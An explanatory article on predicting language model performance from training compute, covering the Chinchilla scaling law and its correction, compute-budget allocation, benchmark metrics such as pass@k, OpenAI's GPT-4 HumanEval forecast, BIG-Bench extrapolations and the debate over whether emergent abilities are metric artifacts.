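# Predicting what language models can do from the compute used to train them

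## Training compute, loss and task scores

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust it until it gives higher probabilities to the pieces that actually come next. In post-training, they make the model usable, for instance by training it to follow instructions. Pretraining at the largest scale costs so much that a developer can usually afford to do it only once per model, so it helps to know beforehand how well a model trained with a given amount of computing will perform.

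The standard method is to train a series of small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to their results, and extend it to the large one. Scaling laws work well for forecasting a model's average error in predicting text. Forecasts have been much less consistent for scores on downstream tasks, which test the abilities users care about, such as answering science questions correctly or writing code that runs.

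### Parameters, tokens and operations

Two numbers describe the size of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable weights, and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text the network is trained on. Each token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Training compute (C) is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in pretraining, each a single addition or multiplication. A machine doing 10^15 operations per second would take about 32 years to perform 10^24.

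The three quantities are tied together by a simple count, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out for the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Nearly all the work in a transformer is matrix multiplication. When a token passes through, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about 2N operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which carries the error back through the network to work out how each weight should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much, and *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for code, gives the reason: every layer needs one calculation for its weights, to update them, and another for its inputs, to hand the error on to the layer before. That makes 4N more, or 6N per token, and over D tokens:

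C ≈ 6ND

The 6ND rule leaves out the computation a transformer uses to compare each token with the others in its context and, in its final layer, to produce a score for every entry in the vocabulary. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) writes these as two corrections to the forward pass, one proportional to context length divided by N^(1/3) and the other to vocabulary size divided by N^(2/3). Both shrink as N grows, so the rule is decent for large models but can be far off for very small ones. For Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23, an eighth below the 5.76 × 10^23 that DeepMind reported.

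### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss (L) measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average over many tokens and flip the sign. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model guessing evenly among 32,000 possible tokens would have a loss of 10.4 nats. A model with a loss of 2 nats is about as uncertain, on average, as one guessing evenly among seven tokens.

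Researchers measure loss on text held out from training, because loss on text the model has already seen would partly measure memorization. When no training text is repeated, the training loss works nearly as well. Loss also depends on the text used and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so a loss of 1.9 from one laboratory may not be comparable to a loss of 2.0 from another.

### The Chinchilla law

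The scaling law that most later work builds on comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then modelled the final loss as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however much a model is trained, because text is never fully predictable from what came before. A/N^α is the loss added when a model is too small to represent all the patterns in language, and it shrinks as the number of parameters grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on too little text. Researchers fit the five constants to finished training runs rather than deriving them from theory, so the values are specific to a particular dataset and training recipe.

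The constants in the original paper turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from a published plot, reading each model's loss off the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula after dropping five outliers. Their version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" traced errors in the original Chinchilla paper's scaling law to two mistakes. The original paper had rounded β, the exponent on the number of training tokens, from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. More seriously, the fitting program averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. This also explained the implausibly narrow error bars, which would have required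 around 600,000 training runs to justify.

The correction supported the original paper's main claim. Hoffmann's team had estimated the best balance of parameters and tokens in three ways. Two of them implied about 20 tokens per parameter, but the formula's original constants implied about 70. The refitted formula also gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found that its advice held up. The refitted constants are still imprecise, however. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half its value, and Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out any ratio between 4 and 40 for runs of 10^26 FLOPs or more.

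### Splitting a compute budget

Suppose a developer has a fixed C to spend. A bigger model leaves fewer operations for tokens, since D = C/(6N). Putting this into the law leaves the loss depending on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N rises, the second term falls and the third climbs. The minimum lies where the slope is zero, and setting the derivative to zero gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Since α and β are nearly equal, this means that the best run has roughly as much loss left from its limited size as from its limited data. Solving for N and D:

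N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the corrected constants the two exponents are 0.513 and 0.487, so parameters and tokens should grow at almost the same rate. It remains to find how the loss itself falls. N^α grows as C^(αβ/(α+β)), and so does D^β, which means that both avoidable terms shrink together:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent is about 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. Halving that loss takes almost fifty times the compute.

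With a budget of 10^24 FLOPs and the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N and C = 120N², so N is the square root of 10^24/120. That gives about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. The law predicts a loss of 1.96, which is the sum of the 1.817 floor, 0.074 for limited model size and 0.068 for limited data. The exact optimum is 96 billion parameters and 1.74 trillion tokens, which lowers the loss by less than 0.0001.

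The loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. By the same formula, halving the model size and doubling the tokens, to 80 per parameter, raises the loss by only about 0.005 nats. Many developers deliberately accept a slightly higher loss because a smaller model needs less compute to run. This practice is called over-training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget.

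### Why two laboratories got different answers

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins studied the same trade-off and gave very different advice. They found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model about five and a half times larger and use less than twice as much text. Scaling both equally would mean about 3.2 times as much of each. The early advice shaped real models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

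Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the discrepancy came from the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights is. Developers normally lower it during a run, and the earlier study had used one long schedule for every run, however short. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the earlier result and then correcting the method one step at a time. Their initial reproduction gave an exponent of 0.835 on a set of web text, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text processed between updates).

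Counting the operations in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.706. Kaplan's team had also given every model an equally long warmup, the period when the learning rate rises to its full value, so the smallest models were still warming up when their training should have ended. Shortening the warmup lowered the exponent to 0.602. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, which DeepMind had thought essential, lowered it only to 0.571. Tuning the batch size and other optimizer settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.497, even without decay.

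Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement between the two studies to how the OpenAI study counted parameters. It left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but in a model with around ten million other parameters they make up half the total. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best size appears to grow faster with compute than it really does. Pearce and Song restated the corrected Chinchilla law in Kaplan's units, simulated models of Kaplan's sizes and got an exponent of 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

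Both explanations include an accounting error that affects small models most, but they differ on how much is left to explain once it is fixed. A newer study gives more support to the tuning explanation. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters under six ways of counting, and all six gave a reasonable law. The thoroughness of their search for good training settings mattered more. They could see no law when they tried four configurations at each size, and they got an accurate one only with 256. This is a problem for forecasting because the extrapolation is based entirely on small models, which are the easiest to train badly.

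### Compute-efficient and data-efficient training

The discussion so far assumes that a developer can always get more fresh text. Under that assumption, training is called compute-efficient, or compute-optimal, when it produces the best possible model for a given number of FLOPs.

Data-efficient training aims to get the best model from a fixed body of text, however much compute that takes. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, treat it as the limit where the corpus stays fixed while compute grows without bound. Compute-optimal training is the opposite limit, where the data grows freely with compute. The fixed-corpus case now matters in practice. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, argue that good text is now scarcer than compute, especially in fields such as mathematics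 or in languages with little written material.

Given 10 billion tokens, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests a model of 500 million parameters, which takes 3 × 10^19 FLOPs to train. A developer with a thousand times that much compute but no more text can't use the rule to decide what to do with the extra compute. The Chinchilla law isn't enough either, because it assumes that training uses every token only once. To plan for training on the same text again, the developer also needs to know how useful repeated data is.

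### How tasks become scores

Loss is a single number that changes smoothly with training compute, but tasks are scored in several ways. The scoring method affects what a forecaster can see in small models.

The score on a multiple-choice test is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. The chance level is the average score from blind guessing. MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions across 57 subjects, has a chance level of 25%, so GPT-3's 43.9% is only about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score. On a test of a hundred four-option questions, luck typically moves the score by about four points, which makes it hard to tell a model with a little ability from one with none.

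Exact match is the usual way to score short answers that the model writes itself, such as a number or a name. An answer gets credit only if it matches the reference answer. Guessing therefore earns close to nothing, but an answer with a single wrong digit also gets no credit.

Neither method suits code, because many different programs can do the same job. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured how closely the text of programs matched reference solutions and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones, so they tested programs by running them instead. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 handwritten problems, each with a description of a function and several tests that the function must pass.

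Their metric is pass@k. The model writes k programs for a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one passes every test. Doing this literally with k attempts gives a noisy result, so the team drew a larger number n (200 in their work), counted the c programs that passed, and calculated:

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k from the n − c failures) / (number of ways to choose k from all n)

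The fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random all fail. The score for the whole test is the average over problems.

The choice of k makes a large difference to the scores of weak models. If one program in 200 works, pass@1 is 0.5%, which is easy to mistake for zero, but pass@100 is 50%, because a random hundred of the 200 will include the working program half the time. Codex, the 12-billion-parameter model that the paper introduced, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Forecasters can see a trend among weak models more easily at high k, though pass@1 matters to a user who needs the first attempt to work.

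### From compute to loss, and from loss to scores

Forecasting what a model will be able to do from its training compute takes two steps, and the first is to predict its loss. The evidence that loss follows compute is strong. Kaplan and colleagues reported a steady trend over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The exact shape of the curve is less certain. Their formula had no floor, so loss would eventually fall to zero, and Pearce and Song recommend including one. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size fell slightly below its straight-line trend at high compute.

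The distance a forecast extrapolates matters as much as its fit to the data. The extrapolation factor measures this distance as the compute of the predicted model divided by that of the largest model in the fit. One of DeepMind's three methods used runs of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs to choose a model size for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, a factor of about 190. Together, the three methods gave a range of 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

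The second link, from loss to task score, is harder to predict, as the same pair of models shows. The corrected Chinchilla law gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher's size and data and 1.97 for Chinchilla's. On MMLU, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Some of that gain may come from other changes, since Chinchilla also had a different optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. But no one could have predicted from the law that a difference of about 0.03 nats would go with 7.6 points on an exam. People forecasting without a formula did no better. On average, 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, which Chinchilla had already passed by March 2022.

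Average scores also hide differences between tasks. Chinchilla predicts text better than Gopher and beat it on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it tied on two and did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

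## Forecasting GPT-4's coding score and BIG-Bench results from compute

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported that it had forecast part of the model's coding score before training ended. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also describes a forecast of pretraining loss. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, it used this fit to predict the model's final loss on the company's own codebase, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very close to the actual loss.

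The coding forecast was more ambitious because it predicted a task score. The models used to fit it were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

### OpenAI's HumanEval forecast

The forecast covered 149 of HumanEval's 164 problems. OpenAI dropped the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well its smaller models did on them. That makes about 25 problems per bucket if the buckets were equal in size. The fitted formula was:

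−(mean over problems of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the chance that a single attempt at a problem passes its tests, and α and k are positive constants. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the pass rate approaches 100%. OpenAI did not publish the constants. If k were 0.2, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute would divide the left-hand side by about four, and a pass rate of 1.8% would rise to 37%.

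OpenAI did not say why it averaged the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself, but the logarithm shows progress on hard problems that barely changes the average pass rate. Suppose a small model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. If a somewhat larger model still solves the first 90% of the time but solves the second 1% of the time, the average pass rate rises only from 45.05% to 45.5%. On a log scale, this tenfold improvement on the second problem counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%.

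Scores often rise slowly with compute, then quickly, then slowly again as they near the maximum. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, point out that a power law for the log of accuracy can follow this curve, while a plain power law for accuracy can't because it flattens from the start.

Because the log of zero is minus infinity, a single problem with no successes would make the average log pass rate minus infinity too. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given many attempts. This excludes the problems that small models can't solve at all, which are often the ones forecasters most want to know about.

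The forecast is of the mean log pass rate, which doesn't determine the average score that people usually quote. A model that solves each of two problems 30% of the time has the same mean log pass rate as a model that solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%. The first model's average score is 30% and the second's is 50%. GPT-4 later scored 67.0% on the full HumanEval, and OpenAI published no forecast of that number.

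OpenAI showed its results for the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for four of the other five buckets were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems. OpenAI didn't explain why, but one possible reason is that this formula, unlike the one for loss, has no floor. It predicts that failures on easy problems will fall towards zero as compute grows, so a few persistent failures, perhaps caused by an ambiguous problem description, would be enough to make GPT-4 score below the forecast.

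Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's forecast, but Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar method on Pythia, an open family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They took the log of the average pass rate, whereas OpenAI had averaged the logs, and added a floor. They forecast the largest model's pass rate on 128 grade-school maths problems. Whether the model had one attempt per problem or a hundred, the forecast was reliable only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. Even then, the error in the log pass rate levelled off at about 10%. An error of that size would turn a true pass rate of 5% into a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

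OpenAI's extrapolation was at least ten times longer than this. OpenAI's small models may have been better suited to forecasting, since OpenAI trained them with the same methods as GPT-4, while Schaeffer and colleagues used copies of the Pythia models saved partway through training.

### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI also gave an example of a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extending the trend would have failed. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In each question, the model reads about a bet and how it turned out, and must judge whether taking the bet was the right decision. The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the average result if the person took the same bet many times. Taking a bet with a 5% chance of winning $10 and a 95% chance of losing $200 is the wrong decision, even if the person happens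 to win.

*Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the difficulty comes from the worked examples in the prompt. In all of them, bets with positive expected value win and bets with negative expected value lose, so a model can match every example by looking only at the outcome. This shortcut gives the wrong answer on the test question.

Among OpenAI's earlier models, accuracy fell as the models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who had only the smaller models would have predicted an even lower score. Perhaps models become able to pick up the shortcut before they become able to work out the expected value in spite of it. That explanation is easy to give in hindsight, but a forecaster could not have told from the falling scores at what scale accuracy would start to rise.

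### Finnveden's and Owen's extrapolations

People outside the big laboratories also tried to forecast scores from published results. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) came out before BIG-Bench existed and used results for the eight model sizes in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It covered 11 categories of task, including translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, which was an inefficient use of compute, so Finnveden plotted scores against loss instead of size. He rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result, and fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves (sigmoids). He then used Kaplan's scaling laws to convert loss into compute. Finnveden thought the sigmoids were more sensible but warned that, with noisy data, it is hard to tell where an S-curve will bend until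 there are many points beyond the bend.

In 2022, Finnveden tested the extrapolations on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, or about eight times GPT-3's compute. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* compared PaLM's results with the earlier sigmoid curves without refitting them. The average over all categories was right on trend. PaLM was above the curve for SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and below the curves for question answering, sentence completion and a set of pronoun puzzles.

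Finnveden did not put much weight on the average, because he had arbitrarily chosen to count every category equally. He had also expected two years of better training methods to lift PaLM above the trend. And he had to infer PaLM's loss from Kaplan's laws, which the Chinchilla paper had just cast doubt on.

BIG-Bench gave forecasters many more tasks to work with. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, which introduced the benchmark, describes 204 tasks from 450 authors, on subjects from childhood development to physics. It focuses on tasks that people believed were beyond the models of the time. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, used BIG-Bench and MMLU results from 36 model sizes across 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute.

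Owen first estimated each model's loss from its parameters and tokens. He then converted that loss to "scaled compute", the compute that a run with the best balance of parameters and tokens would need to reach it. GPT-3, for instance, used 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs, but by the corrected Chinchilla law a balanced run could reach the same loss with about 1.9 × 10^23. Finally, he fitted a sigmoid relating scaled compute to benchmark score. Meta later used a similar method, also based on loss, for its Llama 3 models.

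To measure the error, Owen held out the strongest models, fitted the curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the held-out models' scores. At an extrapolation factor of ten, predictions of aggregate scores were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew with further extrapolation. Errors on individual tasks varied much more. Over half were below 10%, but some were far larger. The forecasts still beat chance and a simple baseline that used each task's average score. They worked poorly when the only data came from weak models, because those models' scores give little sign of a later steep rise.

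The study also predicted that models would reach human-level performance on BIG-Bench, defined as a score of 80%, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOPs of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10^26. GPT-4 might have been a good test of the trend, but OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data and left the benchmark out of its results.

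### Why averages are easier to predict than single tasks

Suppose a forecaster predicts a score of 50% on each of four tasks, and the model scores 62%, 41%, 55% and 44%. The forecasts are off by 12, 9, 5 and 6 points, an average of 8 points. But the model's average score is 50.5%, so the forecast of the average is off by only half a point. Two forecasts are too low and two are too high, and their errors nearly cancel.

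If the errors are independent and typically of size s, the error in an average over n tasks is about s/√n. With typical errors of 12 points on each of 36 tasks, the average would be off by about 2 points.

An accurate forecast of the average doesn't help someone who needs to know about one ability. A company that wants the model for the second task expected a score of 50% and got 41%. Adding a hundred more tasks to the benchmark would make the forecast of the average more accurate, but the company's error would still be 9 points.

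Even for the aggregate score, averaging reduces error less than the formula suggests, because errors on different tasks aren't fully independent. Independent errors of 20 points on each of MMLU's 57 subjects would produce an error of less than 3 points in the average. Epoch AI found an average error of 6 points on its aggregates. Presumably much of that error is common to many tasks, and averaging doesn't remove shared error. Better training data, for example, can raise a model's scores on nearly every task at once.

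Forecasts for multiple-choice tasks were particularly prone to large errors. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem to the probability a model puts on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong answer 0.15, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did.

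*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, made a more pessimistic claim about single tasks. It tested whether tasks that improved quickly from one model size to the next kept improving quickly. For PaLM on BIG-Bench, the gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in the gains from 62 to 540 billion.

Commenters objected that many tasks have few questions, that small models are often guessing and that a single pair of models is weak evidence. The author replied that pure noise would produce a negative correlation, since a lucky score for the middle model inflates the first gain and shrinks the next. Another commenter answered that if the correlation is near zero, the noise must be offsetting a real positive correlation. This seems right, and it is a reason to fit a curve through many models instead of comparing two gains.

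Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, analyzed 56,143 BIG-Bench results from 51 models in six families. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, its parameter count, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. On a random sample of results withheld from training, the network explained over 95% of the variation in scores, with a typical error below 5 points.

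A random sample is an easy test, though, because the network may have been trained on the same model's result on the same task with one more example in the prompt. It is therefore mostly filling gaps in a table. When the researchers hid all the results of some model families on some tasks, the share explained fell to 86%. Larger models' results were also harder to predict than smaller ones', which matters because forecasters usually want to predict the next larger model.

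### What an outsider can check

OpenAI says it registered its HumanEval predictions before training finished, but the public first saw them alongside the result. Outsiders can judge whether the formula is sensible and see that GPT-4's point lies on the plotted curve, but they can't check much more. OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, and its graph shows compute only relative to GPT-4's, which is set to 1. It showed a graph for only one of the six buckets and did not list the problems in that bucket. Testing the released GPT-4 on HumanEval wouldn't show whether the predictions were right either, because post-training may have changed its scores.

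An outsider also has to trust that OpenAI registered the forecast in advance, and can't tell how many other forecasts it made and left out. There is no reason to think the forecast was dishonest, but one published success is weak evidence of how often the method works.

Back-tests on public data are easier to check because anyone can repeat them, but the researchers could already see the held-out scores when they chose which curve to fit. A forecast published before the result can be checked by anyone and can't be fitted to the result. Finnveden's curves had been online for over a year when PaLM appeared. *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4* reviews another such forecast, posted in February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release. Its author had to work from scaling laws and what was known about earlier models.

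In May 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto published their fitted formulas in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* and promised to report on their accuracy four months later. By September they had 20 new models to test, and they found that the formulas predicted scores on several BIG-Bench tasks well. However, these formulas used the models' results on other benchmarks. Predictions from training compute, across models from many developers, were much worse.

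## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

The forecasts so far started from small models that could already do a little of the task. On some tasks, though, models across a wide range of sizes do no better than guessing, and then a larger one does well. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. Most later research uses this definition.

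Wei and colleagues took the idea of emergence from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, "More Is Different", on how large systems come to have properties that nobody could work out from their parts. Anderson was writing about how a system is organized, while Wei's definition needs only test scores. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that a sudden rise in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. They want evidence of a mechanism inside the network that explains the ability, and nobody has looked for one for most of the 137 abilities that Wei's team catalogued. Forecasters don't have to settle whether these abilities are emergent in Anderson's sense, because flat scores are a problem for them either way.

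### Tasks that small models could only guess at

Wei and colleagues gathered published results from five model families: GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM and LaMDA (Google's dialogue models). In most of the tests, the model read a few worked examples in its prompt and then answered a new question, with no further training. The point at which models began to do better than chance varied widely between tasks, as three of them show.

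| Task | Family | Largest run still near chance (FLOPs) | Next run, above chance (FLOPs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.9 |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 1.3 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 43 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 8.5 × 10^21 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 66 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9 |

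The last column matters because the survey had no model between the two runs. Gopher's 7-billion-parameter version scored no better than chance on MMLU, and its 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. A steady climb over that 43-fold increase in compute would have produced the same two scores as a sudden jump. GPT-3's arithmetic is harder to explain this way, since its score rose from near zero to well above zero with slightly less than twice the compute.

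Flat scores can mislead people, as they did on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that it did poorly because it reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. The largest version of PaLM later scored above chance, though it also reads from left to right.

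The compute at which an ability appears also varies between models. LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model used about as much compute as the GPT-3 model that first managed the arithmetic, but still scored near zero. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which had more parameters and more training compute, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons, but testing each difference separately would have cost too much.

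Some training and prompting methods also helped only large models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved a model with 68 billion. Other researchers soon got the same benefit in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different network design. An apparent minimum size may therefore reflect only how people were training models at the time.

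Two members of Wei's team also sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand into those that improved smoothly, those that were emergent, those that stayed flat and about 40 that fitted none of these groups, for instance because they had too few questions. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. A fairly low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were, although arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples. On dozens of tasks even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored no better than chance, and those flat scores don't show which tasks the next model will solve and which no model of this kind ever will.

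### Sharp rises and unpredictable ones

Calling an ability emergent usually implies both that its score rises sharply and that nobody could have predicted the rise, but either can be true without the other. A forecaster who knows the formula behind a score can work out beforehand where it will rise sharply. A gentle change in direction can still surprise everyone, as when falling accuracy on Hindsight Neglect began to recover.

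How sharp a rise looks also depends on the plot. Researchers nearly always put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. For example, a score that grows in direct proportion to compute might rise from 0.1% to 1%, 10% and 100% over three tenfold increases in compute. These scores form a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis the same scores form a curve that looks flat for most of its length and then rises steeply.

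Wei and colleagues include unpredictability in their concept of an emergent ability, because extrapolating the scores of small models that lack an ability can't show that a larger model will have it. This is true of the scores they plotted, but some other measurement of the same small models might show progress.

### How exact match can turn steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers often create the jump themselves by choosing a metric that hides partial progress. Their argument starts from a model whose loss on the answer's tokens falls smoothly as it grows. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the chance of getting one token right:

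p = e^(−loss)

Now suppose an answer has m tokens and gets credit only if all of them are right. If the model's errors on different tokens are independent, its chance of a correct answer is p multiplied by itself m times:

exact match ≈ p^m

With an answer of 20 tokens, steady improvement on single tokens produces these scores:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Average wrong tokens per answer | Exact match |
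|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

If answers are 20 tokens long and errors on each token are independent, a model with 80% accuracy on single tokens typically gets most of an answer right, but its exact-match score is only about 1%. Raising token accuracy to 90% halves the number of wrong tokens and adds 11 percentage points to the score. Raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 70.

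A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. At a true exact-match rate of about 1.2%, a model has roughly a 31% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions. At 70% accuracy per token, the exact-match rate is 0.08%, and a researcher would need about 1,250 questions to expect one correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore attribute jumps to having too few test questions as well as to the metric. They also blame having too few large models, which is the problem with the MMLU results from Gopher and Chinchilla.

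The formula also gives a reason to forecast the logarithm of a score. Taking logs of both sides shows that −log(exact match) is m times the loss per token. If loss falls as a power of compute, then so does −log(exact match). OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to GPT-4's coding results.

Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation before Schaeffer's team argued for it, and had given reasons to doubt that it fully accounted for the jumps. Several emergent tasks were multiple-choice, so models didn't have to get a long answer exactly right. Performance on some tasks with written answers also jumped when measured by BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for words or phrases shared with a reference answer.

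Schaeffer's team answered each of these points. Multiple-choice accuracy gives full credit when the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can flip the score on a question. BLEU and ROUGE also fell steeply in simulations when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. In its usual form, BLEU also looks for matching runs of four words, so a three-word answer identical to the reference can score zero. If a jump remains after switching to BLEU, that therefore isn't strong evidence against the choice of metric being the cause.

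### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer's team tested the argument on four models that OpenAI offered to the public from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. When the correct answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump as the models grew.

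The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. If each digit is one token, writing 12,845 instead of 12,345 gives a distance of 1, but gets the same exact-match score as nonsense. The models improved smoothly with size under edit distance. Because the answers were identical, the difference between the curves can only come from the scoring.

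They also generated more test questions and went back to exact match. On the larger test, every model scored above chance, even the smallest, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as the formula predicts. This is the most convincing part of the paper, because it shows ability in models that had appeared to have none on earlier tests. However, four models give few points for judging how smooth a curve is, and answers of at most five digits are a mild test of the assumption that errors are independent.

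The team lacked most models' answers on BIG-Bench, so it had to work from published scores. It looked for jumps using a statistic that divides the total change in score by the typical change from one model to the next. Scores of 25, 26, 25, 26 and 60 give 35, while scores of 25, 34, 42, 51 and 60 give about 4. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-labelled list, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases.

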